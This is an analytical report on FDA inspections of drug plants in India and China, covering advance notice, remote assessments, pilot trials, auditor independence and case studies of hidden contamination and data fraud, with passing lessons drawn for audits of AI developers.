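In 2008, GAO first reported that the FDA's reliance on interpreters supplied by plants was a weakness. The FDA planned a trial of independent interpreters for May 2020, but the pandemic delayed it. Under the 2023 design, the FDA would use State Department interpreters in 34 to 119 inspections in mainland China and compare their cost and effect with those of interpreters supplied by plants. GAO reported that the FDA did not expect to start until after fiscal 2024 because it was prioritizing the unannounced-inspection pilot and still assessing conditions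 in China.

Auditors of AI developers would face the language problem in China and a similar technical problem elsewhere. If only the developer's engineers can run the internal tools or explain the logs, the auditor depends on them much as an FDA inspector depends on a translator supplied by the plant. Bringing a specialist who can query the systems directly would reduce that dependence.

### Substitutes for a visit

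The FDA has three main ways to learn about a plant without visiting it: other regulators' inspection reports, records requests, and live video. It had legal authority for much of this before 2020 but made little use of it until the pandemic.

The FDA has avoided the most inspections by relying on European regulators' reports on plants in their own countries. These reports replaced almost 200 FDA inspections in fiscal 2023, up from 29 in fiscal 2018. The approach has been much less useful in India and China. European regulators' reports on plants outside Europe replaced about 30 FDA inspections in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five in fiscal 2023, because those regulators were travelling less.

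Some European reports are also unsuitable. Indian and Chinese plants often make drugs for the US and European markets on separate lines or in separate buildings, so a European inspector may never see the part that supplies the US. Standards also differ. US rules require separate facilities for penicillin, to prevent contamination of other drugs, but some other regulators do not. One regulator outside the European agreements sent the FDA a report only three pages long.

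The FDA has not sought agreements to rely on inspections by the Indian or Chinese authorities because, officials said, those authorities have limited capacity and immature regulatory systems. This limits what an AI regulator can expect from similar agreements, since the authorities it trusts are most likely to be in countries where it least needs to send its own staff.

Requests for records are compulsory and can cover many plants quickly. In fiscal 2021 the FDA reviewed records nearly 600 times to get information it would normally have collected during an inspection. It also sent about 700 requests to makers of hand sanitizer after finding products contaminated with methanol. Some companies that failed to reply, or replied inadequately, received warning letters or were put on import alert. Requests can also help the FDA correct its list of plants. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023, it sent more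 than 500 requests to plants that had never had a surveillance inspection, and as a result removed over 200 of those plants from its list.

The process was clumsy at first. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed said it was hard to tell what the FDA wanted. Some plants responded by sending large volumes of documents, and three of the ten investigators interviewed said they had received the wrong ones. AI developers keep most of their records electronically, so a regulator that knew what to ask for could probably learn more from a request than the FDA learns from a request to a drug plant.

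GAO accepts records reviews as a supplement to surveillance visits but not as a replacement. It said in its 2022 report that the reviews let the FDA assess some aspects of a plant's quality controls but are not equivalent to an inspection. FDA officials said that a remote assessment often needs the same investigators as an inspection and takes about as long, apart from the travel. All ten investigators in GAO's 2024 report preferred to go in person except in limited circumstances, such as an application from a plant with a good record.

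Live video was the least used of the three. The FDA did only nine video evaluations from fiscal 2021 to 2023, all of foreign plants and all tied to a drug application or an emergency authorization. Thick walls and machinery disrupted the Wi-Fi, and FDA staff had to work through the night to watch plants in Asia. Plant staff also held the camera, so investigators could not be sure they were seeing everything.

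Video evaluations are also voluntary. The FDA can take regulatory action against a plant that refuses to let an investigator photograph a machine during an inspection, but not against one that refuses to show the same machine on a video tour. Officials said that adding a live conversation, such as a phone call, to a compulsory records review would turn it into a voluntary evaluation, so some investigators conducted long exchanges by email instead. In each of its budget requests for fiscal 2023 to 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require video evaluations. A law on AI audits could avoid this gap by making live questioning and screen sharing compulsory, although the developer would still control what appeared on the screen.

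## Trials and statistical studies of inspections

The official counts show how often the FDA visits plants and how much warning it gives, but not whether surprise helps investigators find more, because the FDA chooses which plants to surprise. If it sends unannounced teams mainly to plants it already suspects, those teams would find more problems even if they gave notice. Measuring the effect of surprise requires a trial that gives different amounts of notice to similar plants. The FDA has tried short notice in India twice, and its second attempt also covers China.

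### The India initiative of 2014 and 2015

From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut its notice for drug inspections in India to one business day or less. According to GAO, FDA and State Department staff already in the country handled logistics such as visa letters and hotel reservations.

*Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban's book on the generic drug industry, gives the fullest account of what followed. Altaf Lal, then head of the FDA's India office, proposed the change after learning that some plants used the usual weeks or months of notice to fabricate records. Companies also arranged the investigators' travel, took them on outings and learned their itineraries from hotel staff. Under the initiative, an FDA official in India took over communications with visiting investigators. He booked their travel through the US embassy because staff in the India office had been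 leaking plans to the industry. On the first visit, the team arrived a day early and found workers forging documents for the inspection.

Eban reports that the rate of OAI results rose by almost 60 percent. The figure is unconfirmed, because GAO's description of the initiative contains no results. Eban also does not give the two rates or the number of inspections, which are needed to judge whether the rise could be due to chance. Suppose the FDA made 200 inspections before the change and 200 after it, and OAI results rose from 20 to 32. A gap that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time even if notice made no difference. The FDA made 207 drug inspections in India in fiscal 2016, so the assumed totals are realistic, but the 20 and 32 are invented.

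The initiative also had no comparison group. It began months after Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies over falsified quality data, and by then the FDA may have been choosing plants that were more suspect or judging them more strictly. The agency also changed several things at once, so a rise in serious findings could reflect the shorter notice or the end of company-arranged travel and leaks. Eban documents well that investigators who arrived early saw forgery in progress, which they would probably have missed the next day. This is good evidence that advance notice can let plants hide violations, but it does not show how often they do.

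FDA officials told GAO that they ended the initiative because it lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and because the agency needed to analyse the data collected so far to judge the impact on its resources, on companies in India and on the rest of the foreign program. Eban, who dates the end to July 2015, writes that the FDA stopped abruptly and without explanation, when it was under political pressure to approve more low-cost drugs. Fourteen months later, FDA officials told Indian regulators and companies that the agency was going back to long notice. The criticism of the initiative's design is fair, but it is a better argument for writing a protocol than for going back to long notice.

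The FDA did keep two practices from the initiative. It stopped involving plants in travel arrangements, and it began having colleagues brief each investigator before an inspection.

### The pilot that began in 2022

Congress later directed the FDA to spend $3.5 million of its fiscal 2021 appropriation on further pilots of unannounced and short-notice inspections abroad, building on the India initiative. GAO recommended that the FDA this time set measurable objectives and decide in advance what data it would collect and how it would analyse them. The agency did so, and its evaluation plan covers the time and money spent on each inspection, the problems investigators record, and surveys of the investigators.

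The pilot began in India in March 2022. China's COVID-19 restrictions delayed it there, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. The FDA planned three phases in each country, with an evaluation after each, and would continue until it had completed about 250 unannounced and 250 preannounced inspections across both. GAO gives the number started by May 2024:

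| Type of inspection | Target | India | China | Share of target started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced (72 hours' notice or less) | About 250 | 94 | 16 | 44 percent |
| Preannounced (8 weeks or more) | About 250 | 20 | 12 | 13 percent |

After more than two years, the FDA had started 142 of roughly 500 inspections. At that pace, it would not have finished until late 2029. The preannounced group was much further behind, and without it the pilot cannot measure the effect of surprise.

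Two-person teams made the unannounced visits in the pilot. If a single investigator made each preannounced visit, a difference in findings could come from the second investigator rather than the lack of notice. GAO does not say how many investigators made the preannounced visits, or whether the FDA assigned plants to the two groups at random.

Team size also affects how to judge a good result. Suppose unannounced inspections raise serious findings per visit by 60 percent, as Eban reports for the earlier initiative, but require twice the staff. Serious findings per investigator then fall by 20 percent. Unannounced inspections might still justify the extra staff, since they could deter violations at plants the FDA has not visited, but the pilot would have to measure deterrence separately.

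Even a completed pilot might not show whether unannounced inspections find more serious problems. In fiscal 2018 to 2020, about 11 percent of foreign drug inspections ended in an "official action indicated" (OAI) classification. If unannounced inspections raised that to 17 percent, a pilot with 250 inspections in each group would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With only the inspections started by May 2024, the chance would be about one in ten. The chance would be better if the starting rate were higher, and GAO found serious deficiencies more often in India and China than in the other countries the FDA inspected most. The FDA could also compare something more common than OAI results, such as the number of deficiencies per visit.

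An AI regulator could not run a trial like this across companies, because there are too few frontier developers to fill even one group. It could instead randomise within each developer, for example by drawing lots to decide which teams or which months of records its auditors examine without warning.

The only results GAO reports are about logistics and come from an internal evaluation of the first phase in India, which the FDA finished in April 2023. Besides the two visits that investigators could not complete, they twice arrived to find another country's regulator already at the plant, and had no difficulty either time. GAO reports no comparison of what investigators found with and without notice.

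In July 2025, the FDA told GAO that it could not begin its other planned trial, of independent interpreters in China, until it received the necessary resources.

### Expansion before the results

In May 2025, the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign plants making food, drugs and other medical products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called advance notice for foreign companies a "double standard". The agency also said it would clarify its policies so that investigators refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect.

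The FDA almost certainly made this decision without a final evaluation. Six months earlier, GAO had reported that officials expected the full evaluation to take several years. GAO's later updates mention only the April 2023 evaluation, but GAO had closed its recommendation by then and had no particular reason to record others. No final evaluation appears to be public.

Fairness could justify the expansion whatever the pilot found, since the FDA already inspected US plants without notice. But the expansion makes the pilot harder to finish, because the FDA's India office now makes few preannounced visits that could serve as a comparison. Inspection procedures and staffing also changed at the same time. According to News India Times, an FDA official said at an event in Mumbai that the agency no longer coordinates inspections through local authorities, as it previously had to. Claud and Dormer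 (2025), in *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections*, note that the FDA lost dozens of critical support staff in the April 2025 layoffs and reportedly rehired some. They expect the results of any expansion to take years to compile and understand.

Early results from India are easy to misread. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) gives these classifications for inspections of Indian drug plants. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

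| Classification | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | 158 (56 percent) | 109 (51 percent) |
| Voluntary action indicated | 106 (37 percent) | 92 (43 percent) |
| Official action indicated | 20 (7 percent) | 11 (5 percent) |
| Total | 284 | 212 |

The number of serious results nearly halved, but the FDA also made fewer inspections, so the rate fell only from 7 to 5 percent, which could easily be chance. The share of inspections that found any deficiency rose from 44 to 49 percent, which could also be chance. The FDA had not yet classified some 2025 inspections, and these may include a disproportionate number of serious cases, because serious cases go through more review.

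The mix of inspections may also have changed. A financial analyst quoted by Rediff suggested that the FDA had already weeded out weaker plants and was now concentrating on complex products and supply chains. Slides by the FDA's head of inspections, Miller (2025), show that the agency prioritized certain categories of inspection during the lapse in federal funding in October 2025.

Even clean data would be hard to interpret. Surprise inspections should help investigators find violations, which raises the number of serious findings. If they also deter violations, that number should then fall. A fall in serious findings could therefore result from better compliance, weaker inspections or a different choice of plants. To tell these apart, an inspectorate needs a measure of compliance that does not depend on its inspections, such as laboratory tests of randomly chosen products.

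### Are foreign plants worse?

When it announced the expansion, the FDA said it found serious deficiencies "more than twice as often" abroad as at home, even though foreign companies receive advance warning. It did not define "serious", say which year the comparison covered or publish the data. The announcement covered food, medical devices and other products as well as drugs.

For drug plants, GAO's figures do not support the claim. A 2026 study by Kwiecinski and Yuan found a larger gap than GAO did, though still well short of double. The figures in the last row come from a press release for the study, EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*.

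| Measure | Foreign | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serious deficiencies at drug plants, fiscal 2012–2018 (GAO) | About 8 percent | About 7 percent |
| Serious deficiencies at drug plants, fiscal 2018–2020 (GAO) | 10.7 percent (244 of 2,286) | 11.2 percent (203 of 1,812) |
| Any deficiency at drug plants, fiscal 2018–2020 (GAO) | 66 percent | 64 percent |
| Any objectionable condition, 2014–2024 (EIN Presswire) | 61.9 percent | 49.3 percent |

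Most of the inspections in the study were probably of products other than drugs, although the press release describes it as a study of drug imports. The study covers 177,170 inspection outcomes, or about 16,000 a year. GAO counted fewer than 2,000 drug inspections a year before the pandemic, while the FDA says it makes about 15,000 across all products. A gap in outcomes between foreign and domestic plants could therefore arise simply because the FDA inspects a different mix of products abroad.

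The release also says that foreign plants "failed" inspections at up to 1.8 times the US rate, counting inspections classed as "voluntary action indicated" among the failures. The study's lead author runs a company that sells regulatory intelligence. The release discloses this and says the research had no external funding.

The FDA does not choose plants at random, so none of these rates measures how well the average foreign plant complies. The FDA also uses European regulators' reports in place of many of its own visits to plants in Europe. If those plants comply better than average, this raises the failure rate among the foreign plants that the FDA does visit.

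Results also varied among foreign countries. From fiscal 2018 to 2020, inspectors found serious deficiencies more often in China and India than in the United States, even though the overall foreign rate was about the same as the domestic one. Part of that difference may again come from how the FDA chose which plants to inspect.

To measure the true rate of violations, an inspectorate would have to visit some plants chosen at random, giving each the same notice and sending teams of the same size. A few dozen such visits a year would use little of the FDA's capacity, and the agency could pool the results over several years.

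### Who chooses and pays the auditor

FDA investigators are public employees, and the plants they inspect do not choose them. Many other inspection systems let a company hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a trial of pollution audits.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to commission regular audits of their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years.

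In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of the audited plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but 59 percent did according to independent measurements. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

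The researchers assigned plants at random, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. This makes the trial stronger evidence than anything the FDA has published about notice. The trial also tested the whole chain from the auditor's incentives to the plant's behaviour. In the compliance condition, honest auditors raise the chance that the regulator learns of a violation, and the plants responded as the theory predicts.

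The trial introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so its results cannot separate their effects. A regulator that adopted only one of them might see a much smaller effect. The repeat measurements were possible because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare readings. GMP compliance is harder to check this way because much of it requires judgement, and two competent investigators may reasonably disagree about whether a procedure is adequate.

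AI audits would include both kinds of question. A second auditor can rerun safety tests on the same model and compare scores, so something like the Gujarat system is feasible for that part of the work. Whether a developer's risk assessment is thorough enough is closer to a GMP judgement. In either case, requiring an outside audit but letting the developer choose and pay the auditor would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Fees from developers could still fund the audits if someone else assigned the auditors and set their pay.

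### Which investigator comes

Inspectors who work for the government can still differ widely in how often they report problems. In 2024, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published an analysis of a decade of FDA inspections in India and China, and asked the agency to explain large differences between individual inspectors. Sixteen inspectors had found at least one problem in every inspection they made in India, 325 in total, while others rarely reported any.

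Chance cannot explain such a long run of findings. In the 2026 study of inspection outcomes, 62 percent of inspections in India found an objectionable condition. At that rate, the probability that an inspector would find a problem on all of 20 visits is less than 1 in 10,000. Some of the 16 may have specialised in for-cause inspections, where problems are more likely, while inspectors who found little may have visited low-risk plants. The analysis does not separate the effects of these assignments from differences in skill, strictness or honesty. Doing so would require randomly assigning inspectors to similar plants, or sending two inspectors to the same plant and having them record their findings independently. The second method would be fairly cheap because the FDA has two-person teams.

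Familiarity with a plant may also make an investigator less effective. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls. It found a higher risk of recall after an investigator's repeat visits to a plant than after that investigator's first visit, and recommended rotating investigators. However, the FDA did not assign repeat visits at random and may have sent investigators back to plants that already had problems. The study also concerned devices, which fail in different ways from drugs.

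If the effect is real, it is a warning for proposals to embed evaluators in AI developers. An evaluator who stays for a year learns where the records are and whom to ask, which a visitor may never learn. But the evaluator may also come to accept the developer's habits as normal. A regulator could rotate evaluators on overlapping terms so that a newcomer always works beside someone who knows the systems.

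### What reviewers do to a serious finding

From fiscal 2018 to 2020, investigators recommended a classification of "official action indicated" (OAI) for 336 surveillance and for-cause inspections of foreign drug plants. Reviewers downgraded 137 of them, or 41 percent, according to GAO. The FDA's field inspection office made about half of these changes, and its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research made the rest.

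The 336 recommendations came from 1,759 inspections, a rate of 19 percent. This review lowered the rate to 11 or 12 percent, after the downgrades and the few upgrades. A study that uses only final classifications therefore measures the reviewers' decisions as well as conditions at the plant.

The field office examined why foreign inspections were reclassified in fiscal 2019 and 2020. These figures cover all reclassifications, most of which were downgrades.

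| Reason | Changes by the field office | Changes by the drug center |
|---|---|---|
| The plant had made or proposed adequate corrections | 54 percent | 65 percent |
| Too little evidence that the problem involved US products or affected quality and patient safety | 23 percent | 15 percent |

The second reason is ordinary quality control and should reduce false alarms. The first is harder to assess because it covers both plants that had repaired a fault and plants that had only promised to. A plant that repairs a fault quickly may deserve a milder result. But a downgrade based on a promise makes it less likely that a serious finding has consequences for the plant. It also makes the FDA less likely to go back and check, as GAO found in 1998.

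Review is also much better at correcting excessive severity than leniency. FDA officials told GAO that inspections recommended for OAI go through more reviews than others, and that reviewers would rarely upgrade an inspection if the investigator had issued no Form 483. Over the three years, reviewers upgraded only 20 foreign inspections. Headquarters is unlikely to correct an investigator who overlooks a violation or chooses not to record it.

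The FDA requires reviewers to write a memo explaining each downgrade of an "Official Action Indicated" (OAI) recommendation, and investigators can read it. Since 2019, the reviewers' and investigators' offices have also looked for trends in the reasons. An AI regulator could publish the auditor's original recommendation beside the final result, so that outsiders could see how often officials had softened a finding and why. Any future evaluation of the FDA's unannounced inspections should compare the investigators' own recommendations, because final results can also reflect promises a plant made after the visit, which have nothing to do with how much notice it had.

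### Whether inspections prevent harm

All of this evidence concerns what inspectors find. There is less evidence on whether inspections keep bad drugs away from patients, which is their purpose.

The pandemic offers a rough test of whether inspections keep standards up, because the FDA made hardly any routine surveillance inspections abroad for about two years. If plants had let their standards slip badly during that time, investigators should have found more serious problems when they returned. In fiscal 2023, as routine visits increased, the share of inspections with an OAI result was similar to that before the pandemic. This is mildly reassuring, but GAO notes that the FDA had not yet classified some of that year's inspections. The agency was also catching up on plants it had not seen for five years, so the mix of plants differed from 2019, and a large share of its investigators were inexperienced.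 Plants may have expected the FDA back at any time, in which case the pause is weak evidence of what would happen without inspections.

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh and colleagues, 2025) identified where particular generic drugs were made and compared Indian-made products with equivalent ones made in the United States. Reports of severe adverse events, such as hospitalisation or death, were 54 percent more common for the Indian-made drugs, and the difference was concentrated in older generics. The paper suggests that intense price competition leads makers of older drugs to cut costs at the expense of quality.

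The study compares equivalent drugs, which avoids a problem with comparing inspection results: the FDA chooses which plants to inspect. But doctors and patients report adverse events unevenly, and a report does not establish that the drug caused the harm. The Indian plants in the study also mostly had advance notice of inspections, and there is no comparison group of similar plants that the FDA inspected without warning. The study gives reason to think that inspections have not corrected some differences in quality, but it cannot show whether more visits or less notice would correct them.

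## Case reports: what drug plants hid and how it was found

Inspection results leave out whatever investigators missed, some of which later came to light in other ways. Five well-documented cases from India and China show both what a plant was doing and what inspectors had found there.

### Contaminated heparin from China

Doctors commonly use heparin, a blood thinner, in heart surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers make it from pig intestines, and China is the main source of the raw material for US products. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) describes a supply chain in which small village workshops extract the crude material, consolidators pool batches from many workshops, and larger plants refine the mixture into the active ingredient.

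Somewhere in this chain, someone apparently began adding oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a substance that also slows clotting. An FDA official quoted in the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), prepared for a House hearing, said it cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. The usual quality test measured how strongly a sample prevented clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the test relied on the assumption that an impure batch would be weaker, so a contaminant that acted like heparin could pass.

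Baxter sold about half of the heparin used in the United States, but the FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied it, Changzhou SPL. When Baxter applied to use the plant in 2004, an FDA chemist mistakenly picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu. He had entered the correct reference numbers for Changzhou SPL, but the system did not flag the mismatch. Another official decided that no inspection was necessary, partly because the FDA had visited Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002. House staff accepted that an inspection in 2004 could not have found a contaminant that appeared later, but thought it might have revealed other weaknesses.

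Baxter's auditors visited Changzhou SPL in September 2007 and were satisfied that the plant had resolved the problems they found. FDA investigators arrived five months later and found serious deficiencies. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008), the plant had set no limits for impurities and had used crude heparin from a workshop that its own preliminary audit had rated unacceptable. House staff concluded that either Baxter's auditors were less than competent or the plant had deteriorated very quickly. The FDA's team also had the advantage of already knowing that patients were falling ill.

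Reactions in dialysis patients revealed the problem. *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis*, an early report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes reactions that began within minutes of starting dialysis. Investigators eventually identified 152 reactions in 113 patients from 13 states, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors could connect the reactions to the treatment because they came quickly and in clusters. The FDA received its first report on January 4, 2008, and had identified the contaminant by March 17.

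When companies tested stored samples in 2008, they found contaminated heparin dating back to May 2006, about 20 months before the first report. GAO found that the FDA had not inspected any Chinese heparin company in those 20 months. House staff associated at least 81 deaths with the contaminated drug, but the FDA could not establish that the drug had caused any particular death, partly because many patients had serious underlying illnesses.

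The FDA never found the original source. The Chinese government denied that the contamination had happened in China and would not let the agency conduct a criminal investigation there. Two consolidators also refused full access, and one kept investigators out of its laboratory and withheld its records. The FDA classified both inspections as "no action indicated", its mildest result. Officials told GAO that, with some exceptions, a refusal was not in itself a reason to detain a company's products, but Congress changed that in 2012.

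Documents sometimes revealed what plants had hidden. One heparin maker in Qingdao claimed it had never exported to the United States, but FDA investigators found purchase orders at a US site showing shipments since 2005, Scrip reported. In a 2014 case described by RAPS, another Chinese heparin maker barred investigators from parts of its site. Its supplier list included a company with the same address as one under an import alert, which suggested that the banned company was selling under another name.

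### Ranbaxy and Dinesh Thakur

In August 2004, a manager at Ranbaxy asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators around the world. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), an investigation based on interviews and more than 1,000 internal documents, reports that Thakur's team found Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Staff said colleagues had forged a written procedure and left it overnight in a steam room to make the paper look old.

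Late that year, Thakur's manager told a committee of Ranbaxy's board that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He resigned within two days because the directors did not support his plan to withdraw the affected drugs and repeat the tests. About a month later, FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib and found nothing wrong.

Thakur left in April 2005. He says the company had falsely accused him of viewing pornography at work, and that its IT staff had planted the evidence. In August he wrote to several regulators under a false name, but the letter lacked detail and he got no reply. He then wrote directly to the FDA commissioner, and agency staff arranged a call.

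The FDA took Thakur seriously but partly wasted his information. In October 2005, officials requested urgent inspections and recommended that investigators collect documents on the day they asked for them, because Thakur had said Ranbaxy fabricated records overnight. The agency then gave the company almost three months' notice. In January, Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at the plants to produce documents investigators might request.

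Investigators still found serious problems at Paonta Sahib in February 2006. The plant routinely threw away raw data, and its written procedures allowed this. In a later letter to the company, the FDA said hundreds of drug samples had been stored in refrigerators before testing, although many were meant to show how the drugs aged at room temperature or in harsher conditions. The logbooks did not identify these samples or show how long they had been refrigerated.

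The two Paonta Sahib inspections were 14 months apart but had opposite results, most likely because Thakur had told the 2006 investigators where to look. Conditions may also have worsened. Surprise cannot explain the difference, since Ranbaxy knew about the 2006 inspection months ahead.

Even with his help, the FDA missed problems at Ranbaxy's other suspect plant, in Dewas. The FDA told reporters in 2008 that its early 2006 inspection there had found nothing significant. The agency also tested drug samples from both plants that year and said they met their specifications. According to Eban, this was not quite true, because the FDA's own tests had shown that Sotret, an acne drug, broke down well before its expiry date. According to its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, the FDA did not send Dewas a warning letter until September 2008.

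Patients would probably not have exposed the fraud. International Business Times wrote in 2013 that the drugs had caused no reported health problems. A patient who takes a weak or degraded pill may stay ill, and the doctor may blame the disease.

The FDA took ten months from Thakur's first letter to send Paonta Sahib a warning letter, and about three years to block imports from both plants. In January 2012, the government filed a settlement that would bar some of Ranbaxy's plants from making drugs for the US market until they met US standards. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the company also had to hire an outside expert to check its past applications, and to withdraw any that contained false data.

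Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur first wrote. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Manufacturing Adulterated Drugs* (2013) lists three felony counts under food and drug law and four counts of knowingly making false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received more than $48 million under a US law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers.

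### Deleted data at Hisun and shredded papers at Hetero

Drug laboratories often use chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample and shows each one as a peak on a chart. An unexpected peak may indicate an impurity. A laboratory that wants a batch to pass can delete the chart and test again.

In March 2015, FDA investigators found that Zhejiang Hisun, a Chinese company with a Pfizer joint venture, had deleted test results from computer hard drives and discarded charts. It had also disabled an audit trail that would have recorded such changes, but investigators could still see that the trail was off. FDAnews' *OMQ's End-of-Year Review Finds Many Issues With Overseas cGMP Practices* reports that the FDA sent a warning letter nine months later, accusing the company of "systemic data manipulation".

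The same review describes nine other companies, some with similar faults. Workers at Mahendra Chemicals in India wrote original data on loose paper, copied it into the official record and destroyed the notes. At a Thai plant, investigators watched an analyst selectively invalidate test data.

In December 2016, investigators found signs of extensive shredding at Hetero Labs in India. *A Peek Behind the Curtain* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the plant's security footage, which was still available to investigators, showed people shredding documents in the middle of the night, hours before the inspection. The timing suggests that staff knew the FDA was coming.

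FDA inspectors discovered both companies' conduct during visits, through evidence that staff had failed to remove. Neither account includes the date the practices began or the results of earlier inspections, so it is unclear how long the practices had gone unnoticed.

### A carcinogen in valsartan

Valsartan is a widely used blood-pressure drug. In 2011, Zhejiang Huahai, a large Chinese maker of the drug's active ingredient, approved a new production process to increase yield and reduce costs. In the new process, traces of a solvent could react with another chemical to form NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The standard quality tests did not cover NDMA.

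The FDA inspected the plant in 2017 and did not identify the contaminant. In June 2018, more than six years after Huahai approved the change, a customer's testing found an unexplained peak, which turned out to be NDMA. Harm to patients was unlikely to reveal the problem, because a small increase in cancer risk might take years to appear and would be hard to trace to one pill.

There may still have been signs that someone could have followed up. Other heart and stomach drugs were recalled over possible carcinogens, and a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal in 2019 found that drugmakers had sometimes disregarded evidence that their products were flawed. A company can therefore miss an unfamiliar hazard in good faith and still be at fault for ignoring an odd result.

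### The eye-drop infections of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, the FDA began investigating an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops. The earliest linked infections dated from May 2022. According to GAO, some patients lost their sight and some died. The bacteria's unusual resistance probably helped health officials link cases in different states.

The drops came from a Global Pharma Healthcare plant in southern India that the FDA had not inspected before the outbreak. When investigators inspected it afterward, they found several deficiencies, including a failure to follow procedures for preventing microbial contamination.

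Some over-the-counter drugs can be sold without FDA approval, so the agency does not conduct a preapproval inspection for them. A plant that makes only such drugs may therefore sell to Americans for years before the FDA inspects it. The agency's rule on never-inspected plants is meant to prevent this, but the pandemic left a backlog of inspections.

### Comparing the channels of discovery

The table shows what first brought each problem to the attention of regulators or customers.

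| Channel | Case | How long the problem had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visit | None on its own | |
| Surprise visit | None | |
| Insider | Ranbaxy | Probably several years |
| Examination of raw records | Hisun and Hetero | Unknown |
| Product testing | Huahai | More than six years after the process change |
| Injured patients | Heparin | About 20 months |
| Injured patients | Eye drops | At least seven months |

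Surprise visits are missing from these cases partly because the FDA seldom made them abroad during most of the period. The India initiative of 2014 and 2015 was an exception, and it exposed forgery.

These cases cannot be used to calculate rates, because they were chosen for being unusually well documented and the table omits every plant that hid a problem successfully. The table probably overstates how often patients expose a problem, since illness that begins within minutes attracts more attention than slow or minor harm. It probably understates how often routine inspections do, since a plant that quietly repairs a fault after an inspection rarely attracts journalists or prosecutors.

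The cases do show how a visit can become more effective. At Hisun and Hetero, investigators found the evidence in computers and camera footage, which they could examine for themselves. *FDA Form 483s From India* (Brennan, 2015), a review of 50 lists of inspection findings, describes the same at several plants. At Aarti Drugs, each production record might have looked normal by itself, but investigators compared the records and found one employee recorded as doing manual work on two products at the same time, which is impossible.

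An auditor of any distant organisation should therefore ask for original records and choose which ones to compare. An AI developer, for example, could rewrite a safety report fairly easily, but would find it harder to make raw test outputs and computing bills match it.

Insiders can tell an auditor which records to compare, but Thakur's experience shows how difficult and risky reporting can be. He hired a security company to guard his home and had no lawyer until 2007. His reward was large, but he could not have counted on it, and a reward from the US government does not stop an employer in another country from retaliating. A regulator that wants such help would need to offer insiders a confidential way to report and legal support from the start, and it would need staff who can follow up on a vague first message. It would also have to verify each allegation, since an insider may be mistaken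 or hold a grudge. The FDA had good reason to check Thakur's claims, but that did not justify giving Ranbaxy three months to prepare.

Dramatic cases can also make fraud seem more common than it is. Most findings in Brennan's 50 documents concerned fairly ordinary paperwork or procedures. According to GAO, inspectors found no deficiencies in about a third of foreign drug inspections from fiscal 2018 to 2020. Some of those clean results may have been wrong, as Ranbaxy's was in 2004, but there is no evidence that most were.

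Better access to the plants' standard test results for heparin and valsartan would not have identified the contaminants, because nobody was testing for them. Stored samples were more useful in the heparin case. Once scientists had developed a suitable test, companies could test old batches to find out when the contamination began. AI developers could similarly keep earlier versions of their models, so that auditors can test them for dangers that no one knew to look for when the models came out.

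## Import alerts and the exemptions from them

Import alerts are the FDA's main way to block a foreign plant's American sales after a bad inspection. Since at least 2013, the agency has often placed a plant under an alert while still allowing imports of some of its drugs.

### How a plant gets on and off the list

The FDA's *Import Alert 66-40* (2026) covers drug plants that do not meet good manufacturing practice (GMP). It includes guidance for the agency's field staff and a "Red List" of plants and the products from them that officials may detain. The FDA can list a plant based on its own inspection, a remote assessment, or an inspection by another government under an agreement. The agency decides case by case. A separate alert covers plants that refuse or obstruct an inspection.

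When officials detain a shipment from a listed plant, the importer receives a notice that describes the apparent violation and sets a deadline for a reply, according to the FDA's *Actions & Enforcement*. To have the shipment released, the importer must document that the plant has adequately corrected its GMP violations. The FDA's drug center decides whether the evidence is good enough.

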